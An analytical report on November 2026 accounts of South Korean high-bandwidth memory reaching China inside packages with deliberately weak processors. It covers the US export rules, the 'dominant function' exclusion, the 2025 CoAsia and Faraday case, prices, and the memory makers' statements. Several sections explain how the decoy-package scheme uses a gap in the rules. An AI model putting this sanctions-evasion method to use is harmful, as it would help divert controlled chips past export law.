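# Responses to the November 2026 reports of high-bandwidth memory smuggled from South Korea to China

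## How US export rules treat high-bandwidth memory inside a chip package

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast, stacked memory beside the processor in nearly every AI chip. The United States has required a licence to ship it to China since December 2024. In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described smugglers who evade this requirement by putting memory from Samsung and SK hynix into packages with cheap processors and exporting the result as an ordinary processor. How the memory makers, the South Korean government and the US authorities can each respond depends on how the US rules classify such a package.

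### What the memory does and who makes it

A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1994 for the problem that arises when processors speed up much faster than the memory feeding them, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an AI Frontiers article on gaps in the US controls. Conventional memory (DRAM) sits on separate chips and sends data to the processor across the motherboard, through fairly narrow channels. In the mid-2000s, the chip designer AMD began work on the alternative that became HBM. Manufacturers make an HBM stack by layering several DRAM dies, each a single piece of silicon circuitry, and connecting them with tiny vertical wires that pass through the silicon. A packaging firm then mounts the stacks next to a processor and seals them together in a package, which is sold as one chip. An AI chip usually carries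 six to eight stacks.

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data with the processor over a connection 1,024 bits wide, which gives it most of its speed. Lapedus's *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* names Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as the main suppliers and describes the memory as scarce and expensive because the DRAM inside it is in short supply.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is often shipped abroad before it is packaged. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) reports that a growing share of South Korea's semiconductor exports goes to Taiwan, where Korean-made HBM enters packaging lines led by the contract chipmaker TSMC. A memory stack may therefore leave South Korea unpackaged and Taiwan as part of a chip. US rules can classify the stack differently on each trip, and the smuggling reports concern that difference.

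### The December 2024 rule

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued the rule. It took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions.

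BIS said it acted because Chinese firms were designing their own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. An advanced processor cannot reach its full capability without fast memory, so restricting the memory would slow China's production of AI chips even where China could make the processor.

The control list entry is 3A090.c. It covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which an exporter works out like this:

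memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

BIS chose bandwidth density over plain bandwidth so that a chipmaker could not avoid the controls by using more stacks that were smaller and slower. Any DRAM above the threshold counts, whether or not it complies with the industry's HBM standard. Ordinary consumer memory falls well below the threshold, while every HBM stack then in production exceeded it, according to BIS.

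HBM3E, the generation in the November 2026 reports, is well above the threshold. If each of its 1,024 data lines carries about 9.4 gigabits a second, the stack's bandwidth is roughly 1,200 GB/s. With an assumed footprint of about 120 square millimetres, its density is 1,200 ÷ 120 = 10 GB/s per square millimetre, five times the threshold. The bandwidth and footprint are round figures for illustration, but modest errors in either would not change the result, since a stack of that size would have to slow to 240 GB/s to reach the threshold.

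The licence requirement for 3A090.c applies to shipments to or within Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. China belongs to that group, and the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Memory going anywhere else in the world also needs a licence if the exporter knows or has reason to know that it is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company but approve one for a foreign company's own operation in China, provided that the operation has no Chinese parent.

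The control on high-bandwidth memory is narrower than the control on AI processors, which in the same rule also covered country groups D:1 and D:4. A stack of HBM3E shipped from South Korea to a packaging firm in Taiwan ordinarily needs no US licence unless the exporter has reason to know that a Chinese company is behind the order.

### Why US law reaches memory made in South Korea

Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean companies, and a stack from a Korean factory may never enter the United States. US jurisdiction over it comes from the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The version for advanced computing items is section 734.9(h) of the EAR. A foreign-made chip can fall under it if the chip is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major piece of equipment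 is such a product. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that once BIS had added HBM to entry 3A090, foreign-made stacks that met the criteria of section 734.9(h) became subject to the EAR.

It would be hard for a memory maker to show that its stacks fall outside section 734.9(h). In the same December 2024 document, BIS set up a separate foreign direct product rule for listed Chinese chip factories. It explained that US-origin tools were so common in chip plants worldwide that one could presume any integrated circuit had passed through at least one of them. That presumption is part of the separate rule, but the factual finding behind it is about chip plants in general. BIS kept section 734.9(h), with its worldwide destination scope, when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

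US jurisdiction does not by itself prohibit an export, but a Korean exporter must classify the product under the US control list and check whether it needs a licence for the destination. A bare stack of HBM3E bound for Hong Kong clearly needs one. If the same stack is inside a package, the answer depends on the note to 3A090.c.

### The packaged-memory exclusion

The note, as BIS published it in December 2024, excludes from 3A090.c "co-packaged integrated circuits with both HBM and logic integrated circuit", but only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". A logic circuit here means a chip that computes or controls rather than stores data.

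Under that wording, the package must hold a logic chip as well as HBM, and processing must be the dominant function of the package as a whole. BIS did not define "dominant" or set a ratio, share of cost or minimum computing power for it.

Under the next sentence of the note, the control still covers HBM that is "permanently affixed" to a logic chip if that chip's purpose is to act as a "control interface" and it contains the physical layer, the circuitry that sends and receives electrical signals. Such a chip moves data in and out of the memory but does no computing of its own. If it qualified for the exclusion, a seller could attach a simple controller to a stack of HBM and call the result a processor. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* credits BIS with anticipating this tactic but faults it for not anticipating a real processor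 built to be useless.

BIS wanted an exclusion for HBM inside a finished chip because its national security concern, according to the rule's preamble, was with HBM exported "as a stand-alone commodity". A Chinese chipmaker can pair loose stacks with its own processor. BIS reasoned that once a stack is part of a finished chip, the controls on that chip are sufficient. A powerful AI processor needs a licence under the processor entries, and BIS saw little to fear from a weak chip. The agency also noted that some HBM might end up in consumer electronics of no concern for advanced AI.

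Without the exclusion, a processor that BIS had deliberately left uncontrolled could need a licence merely because of the memory beside it, and the processor thresholds would have little effect on whether a chip with HBM needed one. The EAR generally treats components inside larger products the same way, with the exporter classifying the product as a whole rather than each part separately.

The reasoning depends on an unstated assumption by BIS that the memory stays in the package. Controls on a finished chip address the danger from the memory inside only if the buyer uses the chip intact. If the buyer can remove the memory stacks in working order, the buyer gets usable high-bandwidth memory regardless of the processor's computing power.

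### License Exception HBM

BIS did think about memory going astray between factory and finished chip, and it wrote safeguards for that case. They appear in a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out. It serves companies that send memory to China for packaging. The main conditions, as BIS described them in December 2024, are these:

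- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that includes South Korea, and must have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly. Sales through distributors do not qualify, and the only permitted intermediaries are freight or customs agents whom the packaging site has hired.
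- The memory must go straight to the packaging site. If that site is in Macau or a D:5 country, it must not be a facility that produces advanced-node chips.
- A packager with headquarters in the United States or a partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the named designer. Any other packager must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them.
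- The finished chip must stay below the thresholds for controlled AI processors, apart from some packaging that a temporary general licence allows.

If the exporter's counts of stacks sent and stacks returned differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything further in that line of business. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

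The exception does not cover HBM3E. It applies only to memory with a density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, and the stack in the example above has a density of 10. A company therefore has to apply for a licence to send loose HBM3E to a packager in China. The exception's conditions also don't apply to a company that sends HBM3E to a packager in Taiwan or Malaysia, because it can do so without a licence and doesn't need the exception. According to TechRadar, the packaging in the reported scheme took place in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia.

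Even if BIS extended the counting rule to those places, it would catch only stacks that go missing on the way to the packager or while the packager has them. In the reported scheme, every stack arrives and goes into a package as ordered, so none would be missing from the count.

### The thresholds for processors

A package that escapes 3A090.c still has to pass the processor entries, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. They depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

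TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third; AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and the exporter must add up all the processing units on the chip.

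The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies with modern non-planar transistors. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in greater numbers. The December 2024 thresholds were:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
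| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Both entries exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers don't design or market for data centres. The table doesn't include memory, so a processor gets the same score with eight stacks of HBM as with none.

### Classifying a package with a weak processor

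A hypothetical package measures 50 millimetres on each side and holds six stacks of HBM3E beside a processor that performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

The package's TPP is 10 × 8 = 80, which is one sixtieth of the main threshold for 3A090.a and one twentieth of 1,600, the lowest TPP at which any of the four tests can apply. Its performance density is irrelevant, because every test that uses performance density also requires a TPP of at least 1,600. The package is therefore not controlled as a processor under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

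The memory is another matter. Six stacks supply 6 × 1,200 = 7,200 GB/s. Where a stack sits inside a package, the note to 3A090.c tells the exporter to use the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package, here 2,500 square millimetres. The density is 7,200 ÷ 2,500, or about 2.9. This is less than a third of the figure for a bare stack, because most of the package's area is not memory, but it is still above 2. Whether this package needs a licence as HBM therefore turns on the exclusion, and so on whether its dominant function is processing. (A larger package with the same memory would score lower, and a large enough one would drop out of 3A090.c on arithmetic alone, before anybody asked about its function. BIS gave no reason for measuring packages in this way.)

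BIS's older warning signs would not flag the package either. Since 2023 the agency has told chip manufacturers to be suspicious of any product that combines HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restates this guidance in a rule that presumes advanced logic chips to be controlled AI chips unless the maker or packager can show otherwise. The guidance treats HBM as a clue that the processor beside it may be stronger than the customer admits, but a weak processor with few transistors would not raise that suspicion.

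### What "dominant function" could mean

An exporter of such packages would argue that the processor is the only part that does anything to data. The memory holds what the processor is working on, as it does in every computer, so the purpose of the whole device is processing. The exporter could add that BIS itself does not count the logic in an interface chip, which merely passes data along, and that this implies logic that computes does count, however slowly. The preamble also supports this argument, with its focus on stand-alone memory and its assurance that the controls on the finished product are enough. Part of the press has adopted this reading. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* that the memory and its cheap processors "become legal exports".

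A prosecutor or a BIS enforcement officer would start from the word "dominant", which calls for a comparison. If any working processor satisfied the test, the phrase would exclude little beyond the interface chips that the note's next sentence covers separately. The imagined package has sixty times as much memory bandwidth per operation as a processor exactly at the 4,800 threshold with the same six stacks. Nobody designing a chip to compute would buy so much of the most expensive memory available and leave it almost idle. TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package when nearly all its value is in the memory.

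That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the note refers to function, not value. Memory also makes up a good part of the cost of legitimate AI chips. The mismatch between memory and computing power is better evidence, because it affects what the device can usefully do. On the text alone, the stricter reading seems sounder for an extreme case like this, because it gives the word "dominant" some effect. But it doesn't settle the case of a processor ten or twenty times stronger, which might be a poor product or a disguise for the memory. An exporter would have no numerical threshold for telling which.

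Whether the package counts as HBM also determines when the law is first broken. If it does, shipping it to Hong Kong without a licence is a violation, and everyone who knowingly took part is exposed to penalties. If the exclusion applies, the shipment may be lawful in itself. Once someone removes the memory, it becomes a 3A090.c item again, and selling it to a new user within China requires a US licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. By then the memory is held by people US authorities can seldom reach.

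BIS does not appear to have settled the question. A non-exhaustive search on 6 December 2026 found no published guidance, FAQ answer or other statement in which the agency interprets "dominant function". BIS has used a numerical limit for memory inside a finished chip elsewhere. Its January 2026 rule on advanced chips included a ceiling of 6,500 GB/s for total memory bandwidth alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000. The imagined package, with 7,200 GB/s, would exceed the bandwidth ceiling, while its TPP would be less than half a percent of the TPP ceiling. The note to 3A090.c contains no such figure. An exporter or packager in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

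## Reports of memory leaving in packages, April 2025 to November 2026

BIS published the packaged-memory exclusion in December 2024, and by April 2025 analysts were describing a supply line to China that depended on it. The November 2026 reports describe a scheme that works in much the same way but with newer memory, and they don't name the companies involved.

### CoAsia and Faraday

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, traced Samsung memory to China through three companies. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only distributor of HBM in Greater China, shipped stacks of HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E, to Faraday, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips to order. Faraday had the packaging firm SPIL mount the stacks beside a cheap logic die made with 16-nanometre technology, which was then about ten years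 old. Faraday then sent the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the companies had made the packages easy to take apart, and said they themselves were using the word "packaged" only "in the loosest way possible".

They also called the shipments "technically allowed", because they understood the ban to cover loose HBM but not finished chips below the computing limits. That reading leaves out the condition that processing must be the package's dominant function. In September 2025, the firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described the same products as "non-functional chips with HBM". Under the exclusion, an exporter can argue that processing is the dominant function of a package with a slow processor, but not of one whose processor doesn't work at all. Neither account of the scheme explains what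 the 16-nanometre die could do.

Patel and colleagues pointed to CoAsia's revenue as a sign of the trade's scale. It had jumped since the start of 2025, just after the controls took effect. The timing is suggestive, since a distributor that could no longer send loose HBM to China would normally have sold less of it. But revenue doesn't show what CoAsia sold or who ended up with it, and the rise could have other causes.

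Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

Most of this denial is compatible with the accusation. The analysts had said that the shipments were technically allowed, and they wrote that "Chinese companies" could recover the memory, without saying that Faraday dealt with Huawei. Only Wang's technical claim contradicts them directly. As TechRadar points out, The Information's sources in 2026 described workshops in Shenzhen doing what Wang had called impossible, though with many failures. If those sources are right, Wang was wrong about what can be done, but their account wouldn't establish that anybody did it to Faraday's packages.

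### The stockpile in China

However much HBM the packages carried, China had bought far more before the deadline for complying with US export controls. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that China had amassed about 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million supplied directly by Samsung. About 7 million of those were shipped in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Washington had made its plans known months earlier. Samsung had stock available and a reason to sell it to China, because it had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips. Its Chinese customers then passed the memory to Huawei.

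Of the 13 million stacks, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues attribute the other 1.6 million to "other providers and methods of shipment". If that remainder includes the Faraday packages, as the wording suggests, the stacks in them made up at most 12 percent of the total, minus whatever other memory makers supplied.

These figures are one firm's estimates, and frequent repetition doesn't make them more certain. The Decoder repeated them with credit to SemiAnalysis. AI Frontiers gives the same total of 13 million stacks but divides it differently, saying Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million from Samsung before the final month and 7 million during it. That makes Samsung the source of the entire stockpile and excludes the other 1.6 million. The two versions agree on the total and the December rush, which matter most here.

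BIS's December 2024 rule covered HBM2E as well as more advanced memory, so shippers would have had a reason to disguise HBM2E as part of a processor. Patel and colleagues also describe the rule, incorrectly, as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

The stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at about eight stacks each, according to the September estimate. The analysts expected Chinese chipmakers to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, after which memory would limit Huawei's output more than processors would. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

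### What the Ascend teardowns found

In October 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify who made the components, found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was an older generation, which GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* identifies as HBM2E from both Korean companies.

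The teardowns are good evidence that Huawei had this memory, but they give little indication of how it got it. CoAsia reportedly sent HBM2E to Faraday, but Chinese customers could also buy HBM2E from Samsung without a US licence until the end of 2024. A stack bought openly in 2024 and a stack recovered from a package in 2025 would look much alike inside a finished Ascend chip. Given the size of the stockpile, most of the memory was more likely bought openly. GMX likewise takes the findings as a sign that Huawei was using stockpiled parts.

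A teardown could provide stronger evidence of smuggling if it revealed stacks made after December 2024, since nobody could have stockpiled those before the controls. In its November 2026 review of the evidence, TechRadar cited only the teardowns of the 910C.

### From exposure to "contained"

SemiAnalysis disclosed the CoAsia and Faraday scheme privately in late January 2025, almost three months before writing about it publicly. Patel and colleagues don't say whom they told. By September they believed the flow had stopped, since revenue had returned to normal, and they credited their own disclosures. They added that other smuggling might well be going on.

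No regulator is known to have been involved in this. A non-exhaustive search on 6 December 2026 found no penalty, charge or announced investigation against CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL over the packages. In February 2026, AI Frontiers was still recommending that BIS investigate Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and it described the agency's enforcement as severely short of resources.

US authorities had been more forceful about processors than about memory. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. After TSMC's chips turned up in Huawei products in 2024, the US government investigated and ordered TSMC to stop exporting AI chips to China (서, 2026, *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, in the South Korean daily Herald Business). Patel and colleagues put TSMC's fine at $1 billion.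 The US may have treated memory differently because sanctions plainly barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, while a company that shipped memory in a package could cite the exclusion.

TechRadar later wrote that AI Frontiers had described the packaged-memory breach as apparently contained. But AI Frontiers had attributed that judgement to SemiAnalysis, and itself thought it likely that others would try the same thing or were already doing so. The belief that the route had closed therefore comes from a single assessment, which SemiAnalysis based on revenue. Revenue would also have returned to normal if buyers had moved their orders to another supplier.

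### The Information's report

The Information published its investigation on 2 November 2026, and other outlets picked it up the next day. The investigation described the packages as a technique that "has begun to catch on among smugglers". The Information's reporters had spoken to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), an account for the technology site The Next Web.

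One of the smugglers runs a chip design firm. TechRadar, citing the hardware site Wccftech, describes him as in his forties, fluent in Chinese and Korean, and with a background in the Korean chip industry. His company looks ordinary on paper. Its processors are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give the firm a reason to order top-grade HBM in volume.

Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia mount Samsung and SK hynix memory beside these decoy processors. The packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors, and couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China. Workshops there remove the memory and throw away the processors, but many of the memory stacks break during removal.

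The scheme differs from the one in 2025 in several respects:

| | CoAsia and Faraday, 2025 | Design firm used as a front, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK hynix HBM, including HBM3E |
| Processor | Cheap 16-nanometre logic die | Server processor too weak for data centres |
| Intermediaries named | CoAsia, Faraday, SPIL | None |
| Way into China | Shipped by Faraday | Through Hong Kong, then by hand |
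| Main evidence | A distributor's revenue | Interviews with unnamed people |

The 2026 account, if accurate, is more serious for the controls because the memory is newer. The HBM2E in the earlier case was already old when BIS wrote the rule, and China had millions of stacks of it. HBM3E is much faster, and Chinese manufacturers were still trying to produce it. In February 2026 AI Frontiers estimated that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was developing a generation three to four years behind those of the Korean companies and Micron.

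Tom's Hardware asked whether this counts as smuggling if it is technically legal, which is a fair question about the first leg of the journey. The use of couriers between Hong Kong and the mainland is harder to explain. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a package that may lawfully go to Hong Kong needs no separate US permission merely to cross into the mainland, and Faraday reportedly shipped straight to China. Couriers who carry packages over the border in their luggage may be avoiding Chinese customs, or they may want no record that connects the packages to the eventual buyer. The press accounts don't say which. Either way, the use of couriers suggests that the people involved do not see themselves as ordinary exporters with a favourable reading of the rules.

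### The price of a stack

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E had sold in China for several hundred dollars a year earlier. "Today it's about $4,000," the broker said, in the words that Stan quotes. At six to eight stacks, the memory for one AI chip now costs:

6 × $4,000 = $24,000

8 × $4,000 = $32,000

서 notes that this leaves out the processor, the server and the electricity. If "several hundred dollars" meant $500, the same memory would have cost $3,000 to $4,000 a year earlier, so one stack now costs about as much as eight did then.

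An increase on that scale is plausible. SemiAnalysis had predicted that the foreign stockpile would run out around the end of 2025, and 서 reports that HBM is scarce worldwide and that China makes very little of it. Forecasts of Chinese output for 2026 had varied widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. AI Frontiers' best guess was about 7 million from all Chinese manufacturers, enough for about 600,000 AI chips after packaging failures, though it warned that this estimate was highly uncertain. Neither amount would meet Chinese demand.

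The price is also a rough guide to the size of the trade. If smugglers were bringing in enough HBM3E to meet demand, buyers would have little reason to pay $4,000. A high price is consistent with some memory getting through and many buyers competing for it. But the price isn't enough to work out how much gets through, and a broker who sells the memory has an interest in quoting a high figure.

If the broker's comparison is right, HBM3E was being sold in China in about November 2025, within about two months of SemiAnalysis's judgement that the CoAsia and Faraday flow had stopped and before AI Frontiers repeated that judgement. Those units could have come from older stock or by a route other than packages with decoy processors. Still, the broker's recollection gives reason to doubt that Chinese buyers lost access to smuggled memory at any point in between.

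### Huawei's request to its customers

Huawei's next flagship AI chip is the Ascend 960DT. Stan, citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers that most of the chip's memory will come from Samsung and SK hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. According to 서, the main buyers of the smuggled stacks are Huawei's customers, and Huawei says the 960DT will perform twice as well as its existing product.

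Huawei's reported request to customers is surprising because the company had announced plans for its own HBM in September 2025. AI Frontiers, which reported the announcement, thought that CXMT or Huawei itself might manufacture it. If the report of the request is accurate, Huawei's own supply is too small or will come too late for the chip it is relying on.

The arrangement would also let Huawei build the chip without buying any Korean memory stacks, with each customer making its own deal with a broker instead. Many small buyers are harder to trace than one large one. The memory makers also have little view of this market. SK hynix says that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, which could be true even if its memory goes into Huawei's chips.

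Customers would need 600,000 to 800,000 working stacks to equip 100,000 chips, and the stacks would cost $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion at the broker's price. The smugglers would have to start with more, because many stacks reportedly break. It is unknown whether couriers could bring in anywhere near that many. By comparison, SemiAnalysis's estimate for December 2024, when Samsung could still ship openly, was 7 million stacks.

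### How far the evidence goes

Stan notes that The Information itself called the full extent of the smuggling unclear. TechRadar objected that The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Without a company name, outsiders cannot check whether the design firm exists, what processors it makes or who sold it the memory.

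Some of this is unavoidable, since smugglers don't talk to reporters under their own names. The mix of sources also makes the reports more credible. A Huawei customer told to find memory and a dealer who sells it have different interests, yet their accounts fit together. The man with the design firm described conduct that could draw prosecutors' attention. SemiAnalysis had also described the same basic method eighteen months earlier, naming companies and using different evidence. It is reasonable to believe that smugglers are using decoy processors to get HBM into China, but there is much less basis for saying how many.

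The many stories published on 3 and 4 November make the case look better supported than it is. *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026), published in South Korea's Financial News, covers nearly the same points as 서 in nearly the same order, including the cost of $24,000 to $32,000 per chip and the comparison with TSMC. Both credit The Information. Tom's Hardware also retells the smuggler's story, and Stan states that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

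TechRadar contributed more than the others. It read the text of the December 2024 rule, found the condition about dominant function, and connected the scheme to CoAsia and Faraday. This helps readers understand the report but adds no first-hand source. TechRadar also cited Seoul Economic Daily for the high failure rate, but gave no number.

The Korean coverage includes some of the smugglers' own views of their trade. 서 reports that the broker, who is in their twenties, told The Information that they did not consider themselves a smuggler and that they were contributing to the motherland. A smuggler who orders memory from South Korea was more worried. He said that several competitors now use his route, and that the more of them there are, the more easily the authorities will notice. He expects both South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and plans to sell most of his stake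 in the company next year.

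## What Samsung, SK hynix and Micron said, and what the law asks of them

Very few companies make the memory that smugglers using decoy processors need. AI Frontiers reports that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce 97 percent of the world's HBM wafers. The two Korean companies alone have more than 80 percent of the HBM market, according to 서. Nobody is better placed than these makers to notice an unusual order for HBM3E, but they have said almost nothing in public about their buyers.

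### The companies' statements

Samsung and SK hynix told The Information, for its report of 2 November 2026, that they comply with export rules. SK hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Stan relayed both answers in The Next Web on 4 November. 서 published a slightly fuller statement from SK hynix in Herald Business on 3 November. The company said it strictly follows the relevant laws, including US and South Korean export controls, and has supplied nothing to Huawei since the US restrictions of 2020. The Herald Business article contains no statement from Samsung.

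Micron does not appear to have commented. Stan, 서 and TechRadar do not quote it, and reporters may not have asked, since the smugglers described only Samsung and SK hynix memory.

A limited search of English and Korean news on 6 December 2026 found no later statement from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. The search did not cover investor calls or company filings, so it could have missed an audit, a supply cut-off or a change in distributor contracts that a company mentioned only there.

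SK hynix had made a similar denial before. In September 2023, Bloomberg reported that a teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone had found SK hynix memory. SK hynix replied that it no longer did business with Huawei and strictly observed US export restrictions, according to The Korea Times (2023). *SK hynix denies chip supply to China's Huawei* reports that the company also announced an investigation and immediately reported the matter to BIS. The published accounts of its 2026 statements mention neither step.

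SK hynix may have responded differently in 2026 because the reports were based on anonymous interviews, which left it no device to examine or customer to question. In 2023 its chips were inside a phone that anybody could buy and open. The company may also have contacted BIS in 2026 without saying so. Still, the 2023 episode shows that it can do more than restate its policy when its products turn up at Huawei.

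In 2023, Samsung also denied having business ties with Huawei, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*. Stan's short news item mentions no such denial from Samsung in 2026, but it may have left one out. China mattered more to Samsung's memory business than to SK hynix's. About 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024 came from China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. When the December 2024 controls appeared, Tsai wrote in the Taiwanese trade outlet DIGITIMES that SK hynix was largely insulated from them and Samsung was more exposed.

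As late as April 2025, The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* described Huawei as an assumed source of Samsung's strong Chinese sales. That is compatible with Samsung's denial of direct business because, according to SemiAnalysis, Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on.

### What the denials cover

SK hynix's statement about Huawei covers only its own sales. It would still be true if a design firm bought its memory stacks, a packager in Taiwan mounted them beside a decoy processor, and a broker in Shenzhen sold them to one of Huawei's customers. It would also be true if a distributor resold the stacks, or if a packager quietly sold some that its client had paid for.

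Similar possibilities came up in 2023, when industry insiders thought Huawei had either bought the phone memory before the 2020 sanctions or obtained it through distribution channels, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone... Samsung Memory Can't Be Assured Either*. In either case, SK hynix would have been telling the truth.

To rule out the scheme in the November reports, a memory maker would have to make a claim about its customers' customers. For example, it could say it had checked how its smaller buyers use their HBM3E and whether anyone buys the processors they make. Neither Samsung nor SK hynix is known to have made such a claim.

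The statements about compliance are broader, but they don't rule out smuggling either. A maker can ordinarily sell HBM3E to a Korean or Taiwanese company without a US licence, so it may have obeyed every rule even if the memory later reached Shenzhen. That changes if the maker knew where the memory was going, and US export law defines knowing broadly.

### Knowledge under the EAR

BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance, such as a Chinese buyer behind a Taiwanese order, to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking can therefore still be found to have known.

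The definition has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, which sums up the inquiry as "What did you really think was happening?" The US law against bribing foreign officials has had the same definition since 1988, and authorities use it against companies whose agents pay the bribes. A memory maker is in a comparable position when an intermediary commits the violation and the maker says it did not know.

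If such a maker knows that a Taiwanese order is really for a Chinese company, it needs a licence for a sale that otherwise wouldn't require one. BIS also prohibits anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A sale between two companies in South Korea is not automatically exempt, because US rules can cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports.

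The packaged-memory exclusion probably gives a memory maker little protection, because the maker sells loose stacks, which fall under 3A090.c on any reading of the note. If the maker is aware of a high probability that the package is only a way to get the stacks to Chinese buyers, it would struggle to argue that the design firm was the real customer. The design firm and the packager have a better argument for the exclusion because they export the package.

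Separate restrictions apply to particular customers. In 2020 Washington barred companies from supplying Huawei, without prior approval, with chips made using US equipment, software or designs. Because that ban depends on who gets the chip, classifying the chip as a processor does not lift it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise describes the December 2024 rule as combining country-wide limits on advanced HBM with controls on end uses and end users. A seller who knew that a package was for Huawei could not rely on the exclusion alone, even if the package's dominant function really were processing.

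### One order and the BIS red flags

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspect an unlawful diversion. Several refer to the Entity List, a US register of companies, including Huawei, that sellers may not supply with specified goods without a licence. The red flags are only examples, and BIS states that its accompanying guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR".

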